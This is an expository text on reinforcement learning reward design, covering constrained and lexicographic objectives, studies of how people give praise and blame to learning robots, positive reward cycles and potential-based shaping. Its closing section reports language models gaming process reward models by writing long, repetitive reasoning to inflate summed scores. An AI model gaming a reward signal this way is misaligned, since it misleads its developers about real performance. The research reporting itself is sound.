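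Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. Therefore, no Markov reward can produce the square root of another reward's return. Some environments may allow exceptions, but the designer would need to know the environment's layout in detail, and the reward would not encourage the same behavior elsewhere.

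This result does not apply to rewards that depend on history. If a learner receives 4 and then 5, the designer can instead give 2 and then 1, which add up to 3, the square root of the original total of 9. Silver and colleagues let the environment depend on the whole history, so the theorem does not refute their remark about risk-averse preferences. But history-based rewards work this way only for goals that assign a value to each total. Penalizing the variance of the return violates the independence axiom, as the choices in the Allais paradox do, and no reward based on history reproduces the resulting ranking.

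The third type of goal concerns what could have happened, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot must always be able to go back, but it does not have to do so. Such goals are useful for avoiding irreversible side effects. They are also useful for robots that train in an imperfect simulation, since staying away from risky states leaves a margin for error.

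Skalse and Abate prove that if a goal really depends on what is possible, a suitable Markov reward exists for each known environment, but no single reward works in all of them. This result again concerns the whole ranking of policies. Letting the reward depend on history does not help, because history records only what happened. Suppose a robot is told to always remain able to go back, and it walks through a door that locks behind it in one building but stays unlocked in another. If the robot never tries the handle, it has the same history in both buildings, but it has broken the instruction only in the first.

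### Keeping serious harm out of the sum

A designer can set a limit on harm separate from the reward, instead of combining both into a single sum. Suppose a delivery robot earns +1 per parcel, and the designer must choose a penalty for injuring someone. The table compares three policies over a year, without discounting.

| Policy | Parcels | Expected injuries | Total at −1,000 per injury | Total at −5,000 per injury |
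|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10,000 | 0.01 | 9,990 | 9,950 |
| Fast | 12,000 | 0.5 | 11,500 | 9,500 |
| Very fast | 20,000 | 0.5 | 19,500 | 17,500 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the extra parcels outweigh the injuries. Raising the penalty to 5,000 makes the careful policy better than the fast one, but not better than the very fast one. Enough extra parcels will outweigh any penalty. A limit of 0.05 expected injuries per year rules out both faster policies, no matter how many parcels they deliver.

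Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why it is more than a roundabout way to set a penalty. The best policy within a limit may have to act at random. If the only choices are careful and fast, the robot can deliver the most parcels by picking the fast policy with a probability of about 8% and the careful one otherwise. It then delivers about 10,163 parcels on average and causes exactly 0.05 expected injuries. (A limit on average harm is therefore not a ban on the dangerous policy.)

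A fixed penalty below about 4,080 per injury favors the fast policy, and a higher one favors the careful policy. At about 4,080, both policies and every random mixture of them are equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose the 8% mixture. A single reward therefore cannot single out this mixture as the best policy, even if the reward depends on history, because a mixture's return is always the average of the returns of its parts.

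The best policy can also depend on where the learner starts, which is never necessary in an ordinary problem. In Szepesvári's example, a learner can stay in a left-hand state or move to a right-hand one. The move earns a reward but counts against the limit, while time in the right-hand state counts in the learner's favor. The learner should always move if it starts on the left at most half the time, but should move with probability one third if it starts there three quarters of the time.

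A learner can still use a penalty if training keeps adjusting it, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that the penalty has to adapt faster than the policy. In a small simulation where the policy adapted faster, as in most papers on the method at the time, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

The second alternative is to keep a vector of rewards and compare the entries in order of priority. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that expected utility takes this form when the continuity assumption is dropped. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to decisions over time. It introduces a condition called "Safety First", under which any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. If the other preferences are well behaved, two numbers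 are enough. The learner first minimizes the probability of disaster and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

In one example, a learner has four steps left and some moves carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one state, it gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so it takes the one with more reward. The best policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike policies under a limit.

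The drawback is that safety has absolute priority. The delivery robot would never leave the depot, because staying there causes no injuries, whereas the limit of 0.05 lets it make deliveries. The second number matters only when options carry exactly the same risk, which is rare in practice. Shakerinava and colleagues cite one earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each objective.

In a single environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough fixed penalty selects a policy that is best under a strict priority. The penalty must exceed about 20,400 parcels per injury for the careful policy to beat the very fast one, and a new environment may require a larger one. Even then, the penalty generally does not reproduce the full ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate's theorem implies.

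Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of many languages for goals. They list limits, strict priorities and sensitivity to risk among the languages that can express more than a Markov reward. But a program can compute returns from Markov rewards efficiently, one step at a time. Two descriptions of nearly the same goal can also differ in how easy they are to use. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to much the same behavior, but the second is easier to plan from, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

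## How people give reward and punishment to a learning machine

Even when a single reward can express a goal, the trainer still has to give it in the way the algorithm was designed to use it. Standard reinforcement learning uses every message from a trainer as a judgment of what the learner has just done, with "good" and "bad" differing only in sign. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether people give feedback this way by watching them train the virtual robot Sophie. The trainers praised much more than they blamed, and many used praise to suggest what Sophie should do next.

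### The Sophie's Kitchen study

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. The participants' experience with machine learning varied widely and averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone and paid each participant $5 to $10 depending on the result. All but one succeeded. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

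Trainers could send a reward at any moment while Sophie kept working. They could also click on an object to attach a message to it, which the instructions described as telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". The learning algorithm treated these object messages like any other reward. The researchers had added them only to find out what trainers were trying to say.

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. This is evidence against the researchers' initial explanation, that Sophie earned more praise as she improved.

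Trainers also departed from the standard assumptions in how they used object messages. If they had meant these messages as feedback, each one would have been about the object Sophie had used last, but for eight people, fewer than half were. In interviews, many participants said they had been pointing out the object they wanted Sophie to use next, or to avoid.

To measure this, the researchers looked for a reward that could not be feedback on a past action. They chose praise for the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Both objects start there, so leaving them there achieves nothing, and the praise only makes sense as a hint to pick one up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards.

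Q-learning misapplies such hints because it credits every reward to the last action. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, and the trainer praises the bowl to mean "take this one". The table entry for turning toward the shelf rises, but the entry for picking up the bowl stays the same. Sophie may well pick up the spoon next, and the trainer has no way to tell that the hint was credited to the wrong action.

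Many participants tried object messages early on but gave them up because, they said, the messages did not seem to be working. Clicking on an object in fact had no effect on the algorithm. Participants also worked out that Sophie learned in stages. A Q-learning program explores almost at random at first, and its progress becomes visible only when it starts over after a failure.

### Why people praise more than they blame

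Thomaz and colleagues suggested two explanations for the surplus of praise. The first is that people treat the learner as a social being that needs encouragement. They may feel bad about sending a negative reward, and several participants believed that Sophie would learn better from positive ones. If this explanation is right, people sent some green messages to say "keep going" rather than "that was right".

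The second explanation is that blame appeared to have no effect. After a negative reward, a Q-learning program lowers an entry in its table, but Sophie, the robot on the screen, carries on as before. This looks natural after praise but disobedient after blame, so trainers may conclude that Sophie ignores negative messages and stop sending them.

Later experiments by the same group support the first explanation. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out once people could direct a reward at the robot itself. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite the same article as finding that people were less likely to use the feedback channel for encouragement when they had a button for motivational messages. The praise that moved to the new button was probably not a judgment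 of the last action.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a robot's looks affect the balance of positive and negative feedback people give it. They mounted a tablet on a robot with an arm and displayed one of two simple faces on it. The cute face had large eyes in the middle, which made the forehead look bigger, like a baby's. The control face had smaller eyes higher up. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a plush toy and put it in a target spot. Each person saw four attempts with each face, two good and two clearly bad, and could press "p" for positive or "n" for negative feedback as often as they wanted.

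Participants rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness, compared with 2.79 for the control. On average, they gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much positive as negative feedback, and the control robot 1.71 times as much. (Sophie's 69.8% corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3.) The difference in these ratios was not statistically significant, with p = .061 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The paper reports this in its results section, but its conclusion states that cuteness has a statistical effect on the ratio.

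The comparison is weaker still because participants tended to rate whichever robot they saw first more highly, and because the robot's gripper broke on the second day of the study. The cute robot may well attract more praise, but testing this would take a larger study.

People gave the control robot considerably more praise than blame, even though half of its recorded attempts were failures. The researchers had told them that their feedback was for later processing, so they had no reason to expect the robot to react to blame. A suspicion that the robot ignored blame therefore cannot easily explain the extra praise here. Encouragement is a better explanation, and some participants encouraged the robots aloud or remarked that one was "trying his best".

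Eggers and colleagues also describe earlier evidence that praise can be nearly independent of performance. In a study of people training a program to play Tetris, 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback even though it played terribly. Such praise can teach a learner the wrong behavior. In another experiment, people tended to thank a humanoid robot but to tell a four-legged one that it was "good", as they might a pet.

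### A separate channel for guidance

Trainers wanted to direct Sophie's next action, so Thomaz added a way to do this in a new version of the game. They could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, which meant "Pay attention to this!" according to the instructions. They could still give ordinary rewards by left-clicking and dragging, but could no longer attach them to objects.

Before each action, Sophie waits 1.5 seconds for guidance. If the trainer marks the bowl, the program picks at random among the available actions that involve it. Without guidance, the program chooses by the values in its table. After the action, it waits for a reward and updates the table as usual. Guidance therefore narrows which actions the program tries, but only rewards change its estimate of how good an action is.

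Thomaz first tested the design by training ten agents with guidance and ten without on a simplified task with no stirring. Guidance reduced the average number of actions needed from 151.5 to 92.6. This was meant as a best case, with Thomaz as an expert trainer who rewarded every action and gave guidance at every opportunity. Thomaz then compared ordinary players who had the guidance channel with others who could only give feedback.

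| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Time spent in useful states | 60.3% | 72.4% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. "Useful" states are those on some route to the finished cake that is at most 25% longer than the shortest one. Players who could give guidance kept Sophie on or near such routes more of the time, so the program wasted less effort on states that didn't help finish the cake. Reinforcement learning is often difficult when a task has many possible states, and here a person who knew nothing about the algorithm could steer the program around most of them.

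The guidance also improved in another version, where Sophie showed uncertainty by looking at the objects involved in the actions it was considering before choosing one. Sophie looked around for longer when more actions seemed equally good. Compared with players who saw no glances, players in this version gave less guidance when Sophie had few options left and more when there were many. Players could not see the table of values, but they could tell from the glances roughly when their help would matter.

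People also criticize actions that a learner has not yet taken. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* points out that a child or a dog can draw a sharp "no" before doing anything wrong, because the intention is obvious. The paper adapts an existing learning algorithm so that a trainer can respond to what a robot is about to do as well as to what it has done. The researchers used it to teach Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot, to move around in relation to people and objects. A robot that learns this way could find out that an action is dangerous without performing it.

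### What "no" asks the learner to do next

Thomaz argues that praise and blame differ in meaning as well as in sign. Praise means only that the last action was good, whereas blame means both that the last action was bad and that the current situation is bad and the next actions should correct it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), likewise describe negative feedback as concerning both the past and "intentions for future action".

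An ordinary reward of −1 conveys only the first meaning. It makes the action less likely the next time the learner is in the same state, which may be much later or never. Meanwhile, the learner stays in the situation the trainer objected to.

The first study only partly supports this account, because trainers who rewarded an empty bowl on the shelf were using praise to refer to the future as well. Still, the learner can usually continue after praise, whereas after blame it has to decide whether to go back, do something more or wait for help. Thomaz built two systems that make this decision differently.

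#### Leonardo waits for a correction

The first system is Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face and movable ears. A teacher stands opposite it and teaches it tasks by voice, such as turning on a set of buttons that light up when pressed. Leonardo follows each request, compares the scene before and after the task, and treats whatever changed as a candidate for the goal.

One example usually fits several goals. In one session, the green button was already on when the teacher had Leonardo press the red one and called the task "turn the buttons on". The task could have meant pressing the red button in particular or getting every button lit. The program kept four hypotheses and began with the most specific. The teacher then gave a second example, starting with both buttons off. Three hypotheses fitted both examples, and the most specific of these was to press any button. This led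 to the right behavior on the third trial.

The program ranks its hypotheses by a simple version of Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the task and D is the set of examples so far. P(D | h) is the share of examples that fit the hypothesis, and P(h) is higher for more specific hypotheses. When someone asks Leonardo to do a task it has already learned, the robot acts on the highest-ranked hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a probability below 0.5, the robot glances back and forth between the teacher and the object to signal doubt. At the end of the task, it leans forward with its ears raised and waits for feedback.

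If the teacher says "good", the program counts the performance as another example for every hypothesis that fits it. If the teacher says "no" or "not quite", Leonardo returns to learning mode and expects instructions. For example, if it has lit only the red button when the teacher wanted all three lit, the teacher asks for the green and blue buttons as well and then declares the task done. The program stores the whole sequence, including its own action and the two it was told to add, as a new example. It then adds any new hypotheses that fit and reranks the full set.

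Leonardo treats the failed attempt as the first part of a correct performance, whereas a typical learning program would treat it as a negative example. This depends on the teacher staying to help. Thomaz expects teachers to do so because, according to a theory of conversation, people respond to the larger purpose behind a question. A robot that asks whether it did the task correctly is also asking for help learning it, and a bare "no" would not provide that help.

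Thomaz demonstrated the system with only a few buttons, which left little ambiguity to resolve. The experiment with human trainers tested only the other design.

#### Sophie reverses the last action

A modified version of Sophie responds to blame by undoing what it has just done. The program repeats these steps:

1. Check the last reward. If it was below −0.25 and the last action can be undone, choose the reverse of that action.
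2. Otherwise, choose an action at random, weighted by the values in the table, as before.
3. Carry out the action and pause briefly so that the trainer can respond.
4. Record the reward and update the table by the usual Q-learning rule.

Going left reverses going right, and putting an object down reverses picking it up. Neither the game's penalty for each step nor a mild "bad" from the trainer is large enough to trigger a reversal.

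Suppose Sophie picks up the spoon when the trainer wants flour, and the trainer sends −1. Both versions of the program lower the table entry for picking up the spoon. The standard Sophie then chooses an action it can take with the spoon in hand, and may carry it across the kitchen. The modified Sophie immediately puts the spoon back, which returns it to the state before the mistake. It can then choose again and is less likely to pick up the spoon.

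Thomaz put the game on the web, where 97 people with no special training taught one version or the other.

| Average per player | Standard version | With reversal | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | < .001 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | < .001 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 | .01 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | .01 |
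| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 | .095 |

Failures fell by 37%, and failures before the first success by 40%. This would matter most for a physical robot, which may not survive many mistakes, and for trainers who lose patience if they see no progress. Players also finished their first cake in significantly fewer actions. The total number of actions fell by 12%, but it varied so much between players that the difference was not significant even on a one-tailed test. The other four results would remain significant on a two-tailed test.

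These results are good evidence for using reversal as a response to blame. They are weaker evidence about what the trainers meant, because stepping back from a bad state could help a learner even if the trainer intended only to criticize the last action. Thomaz and colleagues also hoped that a visible reaction to blame would lead people to use it more, balancing praise and blame. The table includes only measures of learning, so it does not show whether this happened.

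Reversal has limits even in this small kitchen. Sophie cannot undo any action that uses one object on another, such as tipping eggs into the bowl or stirring the batter. These steps make the cake, and after a mistake in one of them the program falls back on ordinary learning. Sophie also cannot undo a disaster, which ends the attempt, so reversal can only help Sophie avoid one.

The program also reverses only the most recent action, so if the trainer reacts one action too late, Sophie undoes the wrong one. If the trainer punishes the reversal, the program reverses that too, so two strong "bad" messages in a row make Sophie pick the spoon up again.

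Leonardo treats "no" as a sign that more remains to be done from the current state, while Sophie treats it as a reason to return to the previous one. Thomaz suggests that a learner will need both responses. Waiting for a correction makes sense when a teacher is present and leading the task, and going back makes sense when the learner is exploring with only occasional comments. A later version of Leonardo that explored by itself tried to reverse an action after negative feedback.

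Neither robot could tell from the "no" itself which response the trainer wanted, but spoken feedback often contains that information. In a doctoral thesis on robots that children teach, Tarakli (2026) proposes a framework called ECLAIR for interpreting children's varied, free-form spoken feedback.

### How often people give feedback, and when they stop

A trainer's silence is hard to interpret, and how often trainers are silent depends on the setting. In the original Sophie study, participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving feedback. Many participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. This timing is poor for Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

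People give much less feedback when they have something else to do. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), the Yale human–robot interaction researcher describes an experiment in which people played a version of the arcade game Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. The participants could press buttons to tell the robot whether it was helping well, but they concentrated on the game and rarely did.

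Candon's group had the robot remind people to give feedback, using either "I" ("so I can be a better teammate") or "we" ("so we can be a better team"). The "we" reminders did not increase the amount of feedback, but people felt the feedback they gave was more helpful.

Candon has also tried to fill the gaps by reading people's faces. In an online version of the game, players' expressions, gaze and head position predicted fairly well which behavior they preferred in their robot partner. But strong reactions often had nothing to do with the robot. One player looked confused and upset because an alien had just destroyed the player's own spaceship for the first time, and a program could easily have mistaken that reaction for disapproval of the robot. Candon now combines such cues with explicit feedback.

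Cederborg and colleagues studied silence directly by showing 26 volunteers recorded games of Pac-Man, in which the player's character eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The character paused after each move so that the volunteers could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". On average, they pressed neither key 30% of the time.

The researchers then told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored so that they looked new. The researchers used each set of judgments to help train a program that was also learning from the game's own score.

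| Source of feedback | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| No instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |
| Told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful, and on the second board it removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. One likely reason is that this group was supposed to press "correct" only when sure a move was the best, which would leave many good moves unmarked. The new instructions always came second, so tiredness may have lowered the scores somewhat. But tiredness would have affected both groups, and the group told that silence meant criticism did almost as well as before.

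Silence can also mean that the trainer is satisfied. Charles Isbell, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier helped create Cobot, a program that took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes, Cobot took an action such as raising a topic or introducing two people, and users could reward or punish it. In five months, 254 people did so at least once. Most of them soon lost interest, but one user gave feedback on 594 actions. This user liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for that user 99% of the time.

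Users gave Cobot feedback less often as it improved. Cederborg and colleagues summarize Isbell's finding as a tendency to stop giving positive rewards once a learner appears to have mastered its task. Cobot's users also punished it less often, because those who were broadly content no longer bothered to correct an occasional mistake.

Sophie's trainers probably gave more feedback over time because they were still in the middle of a single session and their payment depended on the result. Cobot's users could stop giving feedback once it did what they wanted, so its average reward per action, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell while it was learning what its most dedicated trainers liked.

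## Why summing people's praise can teach the wrong behaviour

Because people praise more than they blame, a learner that adds up their feedback can often earn more by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing its task. Such a loop returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. The computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found that most trainers create at least one without meaning to. They call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014).

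Suppose a robot stands one step from its goal. If it steps forward, the trainer gives +1 and the task ends. If it steps back, the trainer gives a mild −0.5, and if it then returns to its place beside the goal, the trainer gives +1 for moving in the right direction. Each of these judgments is reasonable, but the robot gains 0.5 every time it steps back and returns. If it does so forever, its return is

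−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Return for finishing | Return for looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Finishing is better only if γ is below about 0.82. A bigger reward at the goal would help, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 24.6, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. The trainer could instead punish the step back more severely, but a single loop with positive net reward anywhere in the environment can keep the robot from the goal. Knox and Stone suspect that avoiding all such loops would feel very unnatural to a trainer.

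### Extra rewards that cancel around every loop

Programmers encountered positive cycles before anyone connected them with human trainers. They often give a learner extra rewards to guide it toward a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

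Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, this is the difference between the two potentials. Altitude on a hike works the same way, because a hiker who returns to the start has gone up exactly as far as down, however long the route.

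Klassen illustrates this with four places in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between places earns −1, and the move to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip. If the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to each move's reward, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns −4. A round trip then earns −2, the same as without the added rewards.

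With discounting, the extra rewards over n steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. If the task goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the task ends, the result is the same as long as the final state has a potential of 0. The total therefore depends on where the learner starts but not on what it does, so the best policy does not change.

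Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the learner's task, gives it the same head start as using the potentials as the initial estimates in its table.

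People's praise does not cancel in this way. In the robot example, a trainer who gives +1 when the robot returns would have to give −1 when it steps back for the two to cancel. If all of a trainer's feedback were potential differences, it would teach nothing by itself, because every policy would have the same return. Shaping works because another reward defines the task. When the trainer's feedback is the only reward, some of it has to favor one route over another, which makes positive cycles possible.

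### Choosing the action with the most predicted praise

Another solution is not to sum the feedback at all. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The program builds a model of the trainer and repeats these steps:

1. Predict how much approval the trainer would give each available action in the current state.
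2. Take the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer responds, compare the response with the prediction and adjust the model to reduce the error. If the trainer is silent, leave the model unchanged.

This amounts to setting γ to 0. The robot beside the goal would predict +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so it would step forward and finish. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the program can treat the feedback as a label for that action without adding up the labels expected later. TAMER also usually needs no random exploration, because blame lowers the prediction for an action until another one looks better.

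Some tasks move too fast for people to judge one action at a time. In mountain car, a standard test problem where a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the program acts about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER therefore divides each human response among the actions the program took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Human feedback was most useful for learning quickly. Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One earlier method that learned without a trainer peaked at about 50 lines after 120 games. Other methods, when well tuned, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they took thousands of games to get there.

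Knox and Stone were the first to point out that earlier systems also gave little weight to future feedback. The discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward, but Cobot used 0.7, Sophie and one other system used 0.75, and two more used 0.9. The only apparent exception used 0.99 to control a prosthetic arm, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

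*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason not to sum human feedback. It argues that people's choices between pairs of short behavior clips reflect how far each action falls short of the best one. On this scale, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. For example, in a maze where each step has a reward of −1, a step toward the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, because it wastes two moves.

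If a program learned these scores perfectly, summing them would be harmless, because no loop could have a positive total. The scores would equal the original rewards plus potential-based shaping, with each state's potential set to its true value. But a learned model has errors. If it gives 0.01 instead of 0 to each step of some loop, a program with γ = 1 will circle forever, while one that picks the highest score in each state is unaffected by the total. Knox and colleagues note that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT in effect set γ to 0 when they train on human preferences, because they treat each reply as a separate task.

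### Testing different discount factors

Knox and Stone first tested the effect of discounting with recorded feedback. Nineteen people had trained TAMER programs on mountain car, producing 19 models of what a trainer would praise. The researchers then had a reinforcement learning program maximize the predicted praise from each model at various discount factors, for 4,000 attempts each.

At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top before time ran out with all 19 models, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. The researchers watched five of the programs at γ = 1, and all five went around in loops. With every model, the program collected more predicted praise, which was its objective, at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though it failed at the task. However, the trainers had given their feedback to short-sighted programs and might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

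In the second experiment, people therefore trained programs that already used the discount factor being tested. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest path took 19 actions, and each action lasted about 0.8 seconds. One key gave a reward and another a punishment, and pressing a key rapidly made the signal stronger. Training ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

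The frog learned by VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer with a planning method called value iteration. Every 20 milliseconds, the program updates its estimate V for each of the 30 cells:

V(s) ← max [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

R(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in cell s, s′ is the cell the action leads to, and the maximum is over the available actions. The program knows the layout of the grid and makes about 40 passes over it per step, so the frog almost always follows the best policy for the feedback so far. Poor results would therefore reflect a bad objective rather than slow learning.

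Performance fell steadily as γ rose. Judging by the p-values Knox and Stone report, the frog reached the water five times for all ten trainers at γ = 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant despite the small groups (p = .0006).

The researchers also checked each trainer's feedback for loops with a net gain and found at least one for 35 of the 42 trainers (83.3%). An overview in the same article gives 86.6%, which does not match this count. Even among trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half had created such a loop. The seven trainers without one had all given less than 0.63 units of reward per unit of punishment.

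At γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. Some trainers had evidently adapted their feedback to the frog. One in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the reward key had little effect and that "only" the punishment key worked. In each group, the frogs that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the others.

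Punishing every step would rule out positive cycles, but Knox and Stone reject this solution because it only suits tasks where every ending is a success. A trainer may also need to teach a robot which endings to avoid.

### Turning the goal into a new start

In an episodic task, reaching the goal cuts off all further praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by using a continuing task instead. When the frog reached the water, it reappeared at the start, and the program counted later feedback as part of the same return.

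The same change solves the problem in the first example. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step along the correct route, including the step into the goal, and the robot starts again after reaching it. At γ = 0.99, following the route forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 24.6 for stepping back and forth, because the route earns 1 per step and the loop averages 0.25. A generally generous trainer also does no harm here, because adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change which behaviour is best. A loop would still be a problem if the trainer praised it as much per step as the correct route.

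The researchers repeated the frog experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success was now similar at all discount factors below 1 and highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time a far-sighted program had learned successfully from live human feedback. At discount factors up to 0.9, the frogs that received more reward relative to punishment now did better, as one would expect.

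### What short-sighted learning gives up

At γ = 0, a program can learn which action the trainer approves of in each state, but not the goal those actions serve. A trainer who gives +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere teaches such a program only the last step. The trainer must also approve each earlier step, which requires already knowing a good route. With a high γ, a program with a map could find the shortest route from the single +1 at the goal, even if the trainer had not thought of that route.

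Knox and Stone looked for this difference in frogs that had learned the continuing task. They first placed each frog in ten cells off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 frogs reached the water from all ten, and frogs with lower discount factors succeeded less often. Frogs with higher discount factors may have visited more of these cells during training, which would have given them an unfair advantage.

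The researchers then blocked the best path near the water, so the frogs had to find a detour. Nine of the 19 frogs trained at γ = 0.99 found one, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. So even under the most favorable conditions, only about half of the frogs had learned where the goal was. Many trainers said they praised the frog for each correct move. This is one likely reason, because such praise gives information about the route rather than the goal.

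### The problem returns in larger tasks

VI-TAMER updates every state many times per step, which is possible with 30 states but not with millions. Most reinforcement learning programs instead concentrate their updates on states near the learner's current position. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that does this by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the frog's position, and tested it on the continuing task at γ = 0.99.

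The frog now took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the original version. Knox and Stone's explanation is that the estimates start at zero and praise raises them for places the frog has already visited, so the frog keeps returning to those places. The trainer also cannot praise the frog near the water if it never gets there. Starting with higher estimates would encourage exploration, but the frog would spend a long time doing things the trainer had punished and might appear unable to learn.

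Making the task continuing did not clearly improve success for this version, but it may have made success last longer. Four of the 11 frogs that completed a perfect run early on in the continuing task later relapsed, compared with seven of nine in the episodic task, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = .09).

In another experiment, the researchers added a pit that was closer to the start than the water and also sent the frog back to the start. The original VI-TAMER with a continuing task again did best. In the episodic version, however, the program with local updates was significantly more likely than the original to reach the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that the program with local updates was worse at finding positive cycles, and that this failure to maximize the trainer's feedback helped it do what the trainer wanted.

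They recommend short-sighted learning for practical applications and continuing tasks for research on more capable learners.

### Adding up scores for steps of reasoning

Similar loops appear when developers train language models to reason. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution. If the training program adds up the scores, the language model can get a higher total by writing more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that exploited such scores by repeating themselves. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards rose quickly while the text became long and repetitive and performance fell.

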